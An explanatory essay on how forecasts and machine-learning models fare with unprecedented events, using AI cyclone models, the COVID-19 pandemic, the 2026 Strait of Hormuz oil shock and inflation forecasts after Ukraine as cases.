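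All three groups of networks did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms, so someone choosing between them on the usual average scores would have had no reason to avoid the group that fails in Category 5 storms.

Strong storms from other regions helped the networks forecast intensification. Networks trained without only the western Pacific's strong storms, or only the North Atlantic's, still forecast that every tested storm in that region would intensify, and many of these forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. They were usually less accurate than the networks trained on the full data, though they matched them on 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms. The networks trained without strong tropical storms had still seen equally low pressures in midlatitude storms, but this did not help them, because those storms form by a different mechanism. *Predicting regional gray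 swans via translocation* examines this kind of transfer in a real event, Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. The AI model GraphCast forecast that rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar past extremes elsewhere may explain why.

The grid operator can likewise borrow evidence from a country where −12 °C is common, but the comparison is useful only if people there heat their homes in similar ways. If they heat with gas, their electricity demand is a poor guide to demand when millions of electric heaters run at once.

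Sun and colleagues tested one early model on one kind of event, although they expect the main result to hold for others. Newer systems are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the leading physics-based ensemble on 41 storms in 2025. The best AI model, FGN, forecast the storm's path better than the ensemble for about 90% of them, but the AI models still tended to understate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which gains a day or more over leading operational models on path, strength and size. Its developers trained it on a database of historical cyclones as well as on global weather. These results show progress on rare storms, but they do not repeat the removal experiment, because the new models learned from data that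 include strong storms.

### Whether an unprecedented event has a usable probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his terms, a casino faces risk because it can count the results of thousands of spins, while an operator wondering about a first lockdown faces uncertainty.

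The Bayesian tradition treats a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about any event and revise as evidence arrives. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Greece leaving the eurozone and notes that policy decisions already rely on such beliefs.

Bayesian methods give an estimate even for the 30 quiet years, but it depends on the starting belief. An analyst who starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible ends up at 1/32, or 3.1%. One who starts at 1%, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on a century of observation, ends up at 1/130, or 0.8%. The record is weak evidence about which estimate is closer, because 30 quiet years are less than twice as likely if the yearly chance is 1% as if it is 3%.

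Taleb (2020), a former options trader who writes about rare events, argued early in the COVID-19 pandemic that single-point forecasts make no sense for variables with very heavy tails. Three years later, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out why a good estimate of an event's probability may be of little use. Let X be the size of the harm, such as the number of deaths, and K a threshold. The contribution that events larger than K make to average harm is

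K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term is what people usually mean by probability times impact. The integral adds the harm beyond the threshold. Suppose the tail follows P(X > x) = (L/x)^α, where L is a constant and a smaller α means a heavier tail. For α above 1, the integral equals the first term divided by α − 1. It is half the first term at α = 3, ten times the first term at α = 1.1, and infinite at α = 1 or below. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars. Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the worst cases.

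Small errors in the probability can also cause large errors in the size of event to prepare for. Solving the tail formula for K gives K = L × P^(−1/α). Suppose one planner prepares for the one-in-100 event and another for the one-in-200 event. The second planner must prepare for an event 1.26 times as large if α = 3, and four times as large if α = 0.5.

Taleb and colleagues aimed this argument at forecasting tournaments, in which contestants are scored on the probabilities they give for near-future events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who coined the term superforecasters for the best performers, helped lead the team that won a series of tournaments run by the US intelligence community. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that these tournaments were never meant to measure the tails. The question writers chose events they judged 10% to 90% likely. On more than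 400 such questions over four years, the team's error scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that the gains probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how well superforecasters handle tail risks. They describe critics as arguing that it might take centuries to find out which forecasters are well calibrated on such events. They reply that nobody can guard against every imaginable catastrophe, and that anyone who takes precautions against a pandemic but not against a physics experiment destroying the Earth has already judged the pandemic more probable. They think it is better to state that judgement than to hide it.

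The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities change decisions. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Both examples are fair, because a better estimate matters only when it crosses the point where someone would act differently. Taleb's objection is strongest when the possible damage has no clear upper limit. In that case, the operator needs to limit the damage as well as estimate the odds.

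### Using a range in place of a single number

Imprecise probability is a compromise between giving a single probability and giving none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a person's belief as a set of probability functions, which it likens to a committee whose members each hold a different opinion. The lowest and highest probabilities that the set assigns to an event are called the lower and upper envelopes.

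For the event that has not happened in 30 years, the operator might form a committee of the two Bayesian analysts, whose estimates are 0.8% and 3.1%, and a pessimist who adopts the 9.5% ceiling. The committee's annual probability ranges from 0.8% to 9.5% for the event and from 90.5% to 99.2% for no event.

Suppose a contract for emergency power costs €1 million a year and would prevent a loss of €200 million. It pays for itself on average if the yearly chance of the loss exceeds 0.5%, and every committee member agrees that the chance is higher than that. If the contract would prevent a loss of only €50 million, the break-even chance is 2%, and the members disagree about whether the chance exceeds it. The operator then needs another rule, such as limiting the worst outcome, and can see that the choice depends on that rule and not on the data. One weakness of using a range is that somebody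 must decide who sits on the committee. Including every conceivable opinion would widen the range to 0–100% and give the operator no guidance.

### How well people and AI systems forecast single events

AI systems now do about as well as professional forecasters on questions about the near future. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of bots still mattered. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

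In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different benchmark. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The Metaculus comparison is stronger on this point because people and bots competed in the same season.

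These contests measure skill on questions that forecasters can research by looking up past figures or recent news. Typical examples from the spring round, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Success on such questions is weak evidence of skill at estimating the chance of a first-ever lockdown. For an event that rare, forecasts of 1% and 3% would earn nearly the same score in almost every year.

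Training a language model on past disruptions can help with the narrower task of estimating the probability of a supply shock in the following month. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) used an open model that made this estimate from recent news, whereas other language models extend a numerical series directly. They defined a shock as a rise in a disruption index of at least one standard deviation of its usual monthly changes. They trained the model on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025 and tested it on 452 from the next four months.

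They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

| Forecaster | Brier score | Shocks among its most confident 10% of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 35% |
| Past average rate for every question | 0.095 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 9% |
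| Same model before training | 0.143 | 13% |

GPT-5, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, did worse than repeating the past average. The trained model beat that average by 17%, but shocks of this size were routine, occurring in 10% of the test questions. Turtel and colleagues left out the COVID-19 years to study a more stable period, and they say their results cover a single regime. The 452 questions also come from only four months, and one event can disrupt many countries and products at once, so the effective sample is much smaller than 452.

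Tournaments also score only forecasts of shocks that their organisers thought to ask about. Annual outlooks for 2026 missed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz even though forecasters had named the possibility. Recht (2026), in *Beyond the Forecast*, a retrospective on a graduate course about forecasting, argues that evaluating methods by their average performance ties them to past frequencies. Recht prefers to imagine what might happen and plan the response. For the operator, that means deciding now which customers to cut off first at −12 °C. That plan is useful whether such a day comes once in 50 years or once in 400.

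## What happened to forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted thousands of working models within a few weeks, and researchers have since evaluated many of them. Most evaluations cover 2020 to 2023, so they show how the models of that time failed but are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### Electricity demand under lockdown

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, trained three common kinds of model to forecast New York City's hourly electricity demand a day ahead from the calendar, the weather and earlier demand. The third, the support vector machine, is another standard method for fitting curves to data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand for a normal period, from 1 January to 21 March 2020, and a lockdown period, from then to 30 June.

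| Model | Normal period | Lockdown | Lockdown, after updating on new data | Lockdown, with mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
| Random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

The errors of the first two models nearly tripled. This is a milder form of the level shift in case A, where the operator's temperature rule misses by 7.5 GW when demand is 47.5 GW, an error of 16%. The New York models also used recent demand, which corrects part of such an error, and the drop in demand was smaller. In April 2020, peak demand on the New York grid was about 10% below the level Ruan and colleagues estimated for a spring without a pandemic.

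Updating the models on lockdown data hardly changed the errors, probably because there was too little of it. The operator had the same problem when thirty days of lockdown data barely changed a rule fitted to three years of records. Mobility data, which track people's movements through their phones, did help. Ruan and colleagues fitted a small correction that estimated the models' errors from the previous day's mobility, and it reduced the errors by 25% to 39%. Mobility is a proxy for whether people are at work, which the models had no variable for.

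A second study makes this remedy look less dependable. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained three neural networks on data for the whole of New York State. The networks' errors rose from about 3% before the stay-at-home order to between 4.5% and 5.3% in the ten weeks after it, with daily peaks above 10%. Training them only on pre-pandemic weekends, a form of forecasting by analogy, reduced the errors to about 4%. When Wang and Wang then added the new weeks to the training data one at a time, networks with mobility data did worse than networks with weather data alone, and networks with COVID-19 case counts did worse still. All versions had large errors in the seventh week, apparently because the sixth week's data was misleading.

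New York was also one of the hardest-hit grids. Ruan and colleagues estimated that peak demand in April fell by an average of 8% across seven US electricity markets, but by only about 3% in Texas. Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the U.S. Electricity Demand and Supply*, found no clear pandemic trend in Florida's average day-ahead forecast error, but the distribution of hourly errors in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order differed from the year before.

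A model can also adapt too readily. The year-ahead model in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* estimates the current level of demand and assumes that it will persist for the next 52 weeks. In the spring of 2020 the estimated level dropped, and the forecasts stayed low for most of a year, although French demand returned almost to its old level soon after the lockdown ended. Similarly, if the operator lowered the base of the temperature rule to 42.5 GW and kept it there for a year, the forecasts would be right during the lockdown and 7.5 GW too low after it. Over the whole test, a version of the model without the estimated level had a smaller average error in France (3.5 GW against 3.8 GW). In Germany the estimated level helped slightly, so the failure in spring 2020 is not enough reason to drop it.

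### Case forecasts in the United States

Epidemic forecasters had a harder task, because people and governments reacted to the case counts that the models were meant to predict. In 2020 universities, companies and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts every week in a common format. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million of the hub's forecasts of weekly reported cases, made by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead. It compared them with a naive baseline model that repeats the latest week's count and bases its uncertainty on the size of past changes.

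Only 7 of 22 teams beat this baseline for the states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that most of the forecasts beat it. Prediction intervals were almost always too narrow, and at the extreme, one team's 95% intervals contained only 23% of outcomes. Only one team, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale, but it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

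For nearly all teams, coverage (the share of outcomes that fell within the forecast intervals) was highest when cases were low. It dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub's ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts, was among the most reliable, yet in November 2020 its 95% intervals for the states contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the counts in most places fell outside its intervals at every forecast horizon, and the CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts.

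The baseline always forecasts a flat line, so it is wrong whenever cases rise or fall. It still beat most teams in those phases, and Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals. The scoring rule explains how that can happen. For a 95% interval, the interval score is

width of the interval + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside it),

and lower is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of outcomes that should fall outside. The weighted interval score, the main measure in these evaluations, combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the central forecast.

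On a lockdown day at 10 °C, the operator's interval runs from 53.5 to 56.5 GW and demand is 47.5 GW. The operator's score, where lower is better, is the interval's width of 3 plus 40 times the 6 GW miss, or 243. A cautious colleague who gives a range of 45 to 65 GW scores 20. On an ordinary day the operator scores 3 and the colleague still scores 20, so the operator has the better average only if fewer than about 7% of days are like the lockdown day. In an epidemic, abrupt changes are common enough to give the colleague the better average.

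### Why errors peak at turning points

Suppose a country reported 100,000 cases last week, after several weeks of growth at 40% a week. One model extends the trend and forecasts 196,000 cases two weeks from now. The naive baseline forecasts 100,000.

| What cases do next | Count in two weeks | Error of the trend model | Error of the naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing by 40% a week | 196,000 | none | 96,000 too low |
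| Level off | 100,000 | 96,000 too high | none |
| Fall by 30% a week | 49,000 | 147,000 too high | 51,000 too high |

The trend model is useful in the middle of a wave and does worst at the peak, when counts are largest. At the start of a wave, recent weeks are flat, so both methods forecast a flat line and miss the rise. A turning point is a relation shift because the same recent counts are now followed by a different next count. The trend model keeps extending an old growth rate, whereas the model in the previous example kept returning to an old average.

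Lopez and colleagues found that US teams generally forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at the peak. Only 3 of the 26 models assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Death forecasts did better, and most teams beat the baseline on them, because deaths follow reported cases by some weeks. Forecasters could therefore see a turn in case counts before it reached deaths, but they had no comparable early signal for cases.

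### Germany and Poland: a slow turn and a quick recovery

For *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) published their evaluation rules on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, so they could not choose a measure that made the results look better. Thirteen teams made weekly forecasts for ten weeks during the autumn wave.

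One week ahead, the median ensemble beat a baseline that repeats the last count, with a weighted interval score for cases that was 38% lower in Germany and 51% lower in Poland. Two weeks ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% in Germany and 30% in Poland. Beyond that, almost no model did meaningfully better than the baseline.

The German result comes largely from one turning point. In mid-October the forecasts ranged from a return to low case numbers to exponential growth. Several models captured the rise, but in early November cases levelled off, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules, and many models overshot. A flat forecast was right for about half of the study period, which favours the baseline. The study is also small, covering ten weeks in two countries, and Bracher and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary.

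Some models recovered quickly. In Poland, cases peaked in the week ending 15 November, and the ensemble's interval only just contained the next count, but most models had adjusted a week later. In Germany, an average of forecasts by individual people adapted faster than most models. People can take account of a new restriction before it affects the data, but two computer models that did not account for restrictions also adapted quickly, so knowledge of government policy does not fully explain the difference.

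The data also shifted. On 24 November Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record, and only two teams, both Polish, allowed for this. In Germany, deaths rose faster in December than most models forecast. Total cases had levelled off, but cases were still rising among the oldest people, who were most likely to die. Most of the models did not include age as a variable.

### Human forecasters at the British peak

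*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can see a turn coming when a model cannot. It compared the combined forecasts that 90 volunteers made from May to August 2021 with the ensemble of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Of the volunteers, 21 described themselves as experts.

All the approaches forecast too few cases at first, overshot the peak on 17 July, and forecast far too many cases for the next three weeks. Two weeks ahead, the 90% intervals of the crowd and the Hub ensemble each contained 9 of 13 outcomes, or 69%. The crowd scored 5% worse than the Hub on raw counts but 9% better on a logarithmic scale. When the outcome is 100, scoring on raw counts penalises a forecast of 200 twice as heavily as a forecast of 50, while the logarithmic scale penalises them equally. The Hub's forecasts tended to be lower, which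 improved its scores after the peak and worsened them during the rise.

The comparison between the crowd and the Hub ensemble is imperfect because the volunteers could consult models, the ensemble included the crowd's forecast, and the study's authors made 22% of the individual forecasts. Still, human judgement did not clearly reduce forecast errors around the July peak.

A second kind of relation shift occurred when vaccination, the Delta variant and a younger group of infected people changed the link between cases and deaths. After cases peaked, forecasters expected deaths to fall, but deaths kept rising slowly. Bosse and colleagues also tried a method in which volunteers forecast only how fast the virus would spread, and a model converted the resulting cases into deaths using a fixed ratio. Two weeks ahead, this method's error on deaths was about twice that of the Hub ensemble, and its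 90% intervals contained only 46% of outcomes.

### Influenza after the pandemic

The pandemic also disrupted the forecasting of other diseases. Influenza almost disappeared from the US in the winter of 2020–21, then came back late in the following season and early in the one after. FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project, also switched to a new target, weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, for which teams had little past data. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that six of 23 models beat the naive baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second.

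The table shows how many outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals of the FluSight ensemble.

| Coverage of 95% intervals | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Season average, one week ahead | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| Season average, four weeks ahead | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| Worst week, one week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Worst week, four weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

Coverage fell as the horizon grew, as expected, because each extra week gives conditions more time to change. It fell much more within a season. In the autumn of 2022, admissions climbed steeply to a peak of 26,600 a week in early December, and the one-week forecasts were worst for late November. A planner who knew only the season's average coverage of 85.7% would have trusted the intervals too much in the weeks when hospitals most needed them. The worst week includes forecasts for 52 states and territories, but the same wave hit them all, so it is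 closer to one bad event than to 52.

From October to January, only one model kept its coverage above 80%. It relied on human judgement, but its team submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation, so this is weak evidence that people do better in such periods. The evaluation also predates the AI systems that matched professional forecasters in 2026, but the contests in which they did so did not test epidemic peaks.

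### Retail sales when the shops closed

*Post-script*, by Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, updates their 2019 review of retail forecasting to cover the pandemic and new research on machine learning. *Data Science, Quarantined*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on interviews with analytics managers early in the pandemic. Demand for clothing collapsed while demand for toilet paper soared. One manager said the company's automated forecasting models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well." Companies set their machine-learning demand models aside and used simple rules instead, such as a moving average or whatever they had shipped the day before. The managers gave no error figures, so the interviews don't show how large the forecast errors were.

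Eight weeks of zero sales can distort a forecast. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 coats a week, closes for eight weeks, and then sells 100 a week again.

- An average over the past 52 weeks gives 85 coats at reopening, which is 15% too low, and it takes almost a year to recover fully.
- An average over the past four weeks gives zero at reopening and is right again after four weeks.
- A forecast that copies the same week of the previous year is right at reopening, but it gives zero for eight weeks the following spring.

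The last error appears long after the shock, when nobody may be looking for it. It happens because sales are not the same as demand. A closed shop sells no coats, however many people want one, and a shop with empty shelves sells less toilet paper than its customers would buy. A model trained on those records treats the closure as a lack of demand.

### Sepsis alerts and COVID-19 scans

A shock can change the mix of patients in hospitals as well as their outcomes. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program, to alert staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared its alerts in four health systems in the calendar weeks three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159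 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained of too many.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but this can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 953 out of 6,634, or 14%. The remaining 410 alerts a day came from sicker patients, from the model wrongly flagging COVID-19 as sepsis, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts cannot show how much each contributed.

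A rise in sepsis alerts can come from sicker patients (an input shift) or from a model that raises more false alarms (a relation shift), and the alert count alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports figures for a sepsis model in 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it, so about 14% of all stays produced an alert, with six false alerts for every true one. Suppose the share of stays with an alert doubles to 28%. If the model works as before and more patients have sepsis, about 70% of the alerts a nurse answers are true. If sepsis is as rare as before and the model raises more false alarms, only about 7% are true.

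The pandemic also prompted researchers to build new models in a hurry. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate*, by Roberts and colleagues, reviewed models that used chest X-rays and CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The search covered January to early October 2020 and found 2,212 papers, of which 61 passed quality screening and were examined in detail. None of the models in those 61 papers was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

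Many of these models failed because they learned the wrong thing in training, not because the world changed afterwards. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks had the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that X-ray models built in the same way as those in recent studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, which are image features unrelated to the disease. One cause was that developers had taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so a model could score well by recognising the collection. Testing on images from elsewhere did not always expose the problem, because the same shortcuts sometimes worked there too.

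## What happened to economic forecasts when war cut energy supplies

The pandemic mostly disrupted demand. In 2026 a war cut the supply of oil, and this time forecasters had named the danger in advance.

The Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage between Iran and Oman, carried nearly a fifth of the world's oil supply before the US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Most tankers then stayed away because Iran threatened to attack ships and insurers cancelled their cover, though nobody physically blocked the strait, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Storage tanks filled with oil that could not leave, and producers had to cut output. EIA estimates that this lost output, called shut-in production, peaked in May at 10.9 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world output.

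### The forecasts month by month

EIA's monthly outlook includes a forecast of the average price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, for the whole year. The January 2026 forecast was $56 a barrel. The table gives the later forecasts, with the main assumption behind each and the price that followed.

| Outlook | What EIA assumed about supply | Forecast for 2026 | Brent's average that month |
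|---|---|---|---|
| February | Iranian output stays stable | $58 | $71 on 27 February |
| March | Shut-in production peaks in early April, then eases | $79 | $103 |
| April | The conflict ends by the end of April | $96 | $117 |
| May | The strait stays closed until late May | $95 | $107 |
| June | Shipments resume between July and September | $95 | $85 |
| July | Trade returns to near normal by the end of the year | $82 | $84 |
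| August | Severe limits on shipping last through August | $87 | $91 |
| September | Some limits on exports last to the end of the year | $91 | $114 |
| October | Limits last, but convoys and other routes raise exports | $96 | $124 |
| November | Limits last, and shut-in production stays flat | $97 | not yet known |

From March to June, EIA postponed its expected reopening date each time the strait stayed closed. This resembles a model that keeps returning to an old average, except that here people supplied the average. In April, EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, said in a press release that the agency had to assume how long the closure would last before it could run its model. Abbey added that nobody had seen the strait close before, and "we've never seen it reopen".

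On 18 June the US and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end the conflict and reopen the strait, and in July EIA cut its Brent forecast for the year by $13 a barrel. Brent had fallen as low as $69 on 2 July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA raises third-quarter Brent forecast to $85/bbl on Strait of Hormuz disruptions*, but attacks on tankers then resumed. By 24 July the strait was largely blocked again and Brent was back at about $100, according to Nguyen's *Pressure on the oil market is mounting* (Commerzbank, 2026). EIA then raised its forecast four times, starting with the August revision covered in S&P Global's *US EIA raises Brent outlook to $87/b on Hormuz shipping constraints* (2026). Brent averaged $124 in October, its highest monthly average since July 2022.

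### How large the errors were

In February, EIA forecast that Brent crude would average $57 a barrel from April to June, but it averaged $103, or 80% more. EIA's March forecast for the same three months, $91, was $12 too low, and its April forecast, $115, was $12 too high. In June, EIA forecast $105 for both June and July, about $20 too high in each month. In September, it expected prices to stay near August's $91, but they were $23 and $33 higher in the next two months.

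The April forecast of $96 for the whole year was within $1 of November's forecast because its errors cancelled. EIA expected prices to peak between April and June and fall below $90 by the end of the year, but the highest price so far came in October. Annual averages become easier to forecast as the year goes on. By November EIA knew ten of the twelve monthly prices, so a $30 error in each of the other two would change the annual average by only $5.

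As in the earlier examples, a forecast of "same as last month" is a useful yardstick. The table compares it with EIA's forecast for the next quarter or the quarter that had just begun.

| Outlook | Quarter | EIA | Same as last month | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | April–June | $57 | $67 | $103 |
| April | April–June | $115 | $103 | $103 |
| June | July–September | $101 | $107 | $96 |
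| July | July–September | $74 | $85 | $96 |

EIA's forecasts missed by $21 on average and the naive forecasts by $14.50. Four forecasts of two quarters are very little evidence, and the naive forecast was exactly right in April by luck. Even so, the comparison does not suggest that detailed supply modelling made the price forecasts more accurate during the war.

### Which errors came from the assumption and which from the model

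EIA estimates how much oil the world will produce and consume. The difference goes into or out of storage, and falling stocks push the price up. People choose the reopening date as an assumption, and the model uses it to calculate lost production, consumption, stocks and then a price. EIA also added a risk premium for the fear of further disruption.

EIA's February forecast went wrong mainly because it assumed stable Iranian output. On that assumption, EIA expected the world to produce 3.1 million barrels a day more than it used, so it was reasonable to forecast a falling price. The price rose instead, and the size of the supply loss explains most of the increase. According to S&P Global's *Prolonged war could send oil up to $115/b* (2026), the World Bank estimates that when a geopolitical shock cuts oil production by 1%, the price typically rises by more than 11%. World output in 2026 is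 about 5.7% below the level implied by EIA's February growth forecast, which by this estimate means a price at least 63% higher. November's estimate of $97 is 68% above February's $58. This one match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that someone who had known the size of the loss in February could have forecast the year's average price fairly well.

The model also failed from month to month. In September EIA expected shut-in production of 5.7 million barrels a day for the rest of the year and a price of about $91. In October shut-in production was 2.5 million, less than half of what EIA had assumed, yet the price was $124. In May the loss had been more than four times as large and the price $17 lower, which makes this a relation shift in the terms used earlier. EIA attributes the autumn increase to shrinking stocks, attacks on a Saudi pipeline and a severe shortage of diesel, which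 made refiners bid for more crude. By November it also cited attacks on tankers and a sharp rise in the cost of hiring them.

The model also wrongly predicted how people would respond to high prices. In February EIA expected world consumption to grow by 1.2 million barrels a day in 2026, but by November it expected a fall of 2.0 million, much of it in China. In May EIA estimated that stocks would shrink by 8.5 million barrels a day from April to June, and by September it had cut that estimate to 3.9 million. Lower demand probably helped keep spring prices below the April forecast.

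In April, the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2026) raised its oil price forecast for the year by $26, to $86, assuming that the worst disruption would end shortly and that shipping would be close to normal by October. It also gave a figure of up to $115 for a longer war. The year's average is on course to be between the two. Publishing both figures let readers see how much the forecast depended on the length of the war, which is hard to see from a single figure.

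In February, a probability-weighted average of the two outcomes would still have been a poor forecast. If EIA had put a 20% chance on a closure that would raise the year's average price from $58 to $97, the weighted forecast would have been 0.8 × $58 + 0.2 × $97 ≈ $66. That is too high if the strait stays open and far too low if it closes.

### What option prices implied before the war

Traders were more worried than the February forecast suggests. *Top energy expert says probability the U.S. will attack Iran soon is 75%* (Ma, 2026) appeared on 1 February. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *Oil Traders Rush to Hedge Iran Risk After Wild Start to Year* (2026) put Brent above $72 and cited analysts who attributed as much as $10 of this to the risk of war. A price alone cannot show how likely traders thought a disaster was. A $10 premium is equally consistent with a 50% chance of a $20 jump and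 an 18% chance of a $55 jump, which would take Brent from $62 to April's $117.

Option prices can separate the two. A call option gives its owner the right to buy oil at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose a trader buys a call with a strike of $100 and sells one with a strike of $101. The pair pays $1 if oil ends above $101 and nothing if it ends below $100. If the pair costs 2 cents, the implied chance of oil ending above $100 is roughly 2%. Repeating this for every strike gives a probability distribution for the oil price. DeSimone and Shih, of the data company OptionMetrics, use a refined version of this method on Brent.

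The Bank of Canada has published the distribution of future oil prices implied by options on 27 February, the day before the war began. The average expected price one month ahead was about $73, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were $30 apart. If prices follow a lognormal distribution, the usual starting point in option pricing, those figures imply a 2% chance of a price above $100 and a 0.2% chance of one above $115. The options market probably put the chances of such high prices somewhat higher, since traders were already paying extra for calls in late January, in the longest such run for about 14 months, according to Longley and Gindis, in *Oil options on longest bullish run since 2024 as Iran risk looms*. But even several times 2% is a small chance. Spot Brent averaged $103 in March and $117 in April, though options settle against futures, whose prices can differ from the spot price.

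The 75% chance of an attack was consistent with the small chance of $100 oil. The US had bombed Iran in June 2025 without the strait closing, so a trader could reasonably expect an attack without a lasting loss of supply.

These figures come from option prices, which reflect both the chance of an event and how much buyers want protection from it, because people will pay more for a dollar that arrives in a crisis than one that arrives in good times. The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* explains that economists call such probabilities risk-neutral for this reason. They usually overstate the chance of events that buyers fear, which makes the low figures for February more striking.

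Oil option prices reacted to the war faster than the official forecasts did, but they predicted the next turn no better. By 4 May the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the oil prices they implied had grown to $70. In late May, according to investingLive's *Oil slips in Asia as Hormuz deal hopes offset renewed Iran hostilities* (2026), options implied a 37% chance of oil above $100 within three months. The Bank of Canada found that by late June the one-month distribution looked much as it had before the Strait of Hormuz closed. A month later the strait was largely blocked again.

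### Inflation forecasts after the invasion of Ukraine

Central banks had made a similar mistake four years earlier. In December 2021, European Central Bank (ECB) staff forecast euro area inflation of 3.2% for 2022, but it came to 8.4%. In November 2021, the Bank of England expected UK inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cut gas supplies to Europe and drove up energy prices, but the invasion cannot explain all of the ECB's error, because euro area inflation had already reached 5.1% in January.

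ECB staff take oil and gas prices from futures markets and feed them into their main models as assumptions, so any error in futures prices carries over into the inflation forecast. When the staff reviewed their errors in 2022, they attributed most of them to energy prices, and the rest partly to economies reopening after lockdown and to shortages of parts and materials. In March 2022 they had published a baseline inflation forecast of 5.1% and two scenarios with worse energy disruption. The severe scenario put inflation at 7.1%, which was still too low.

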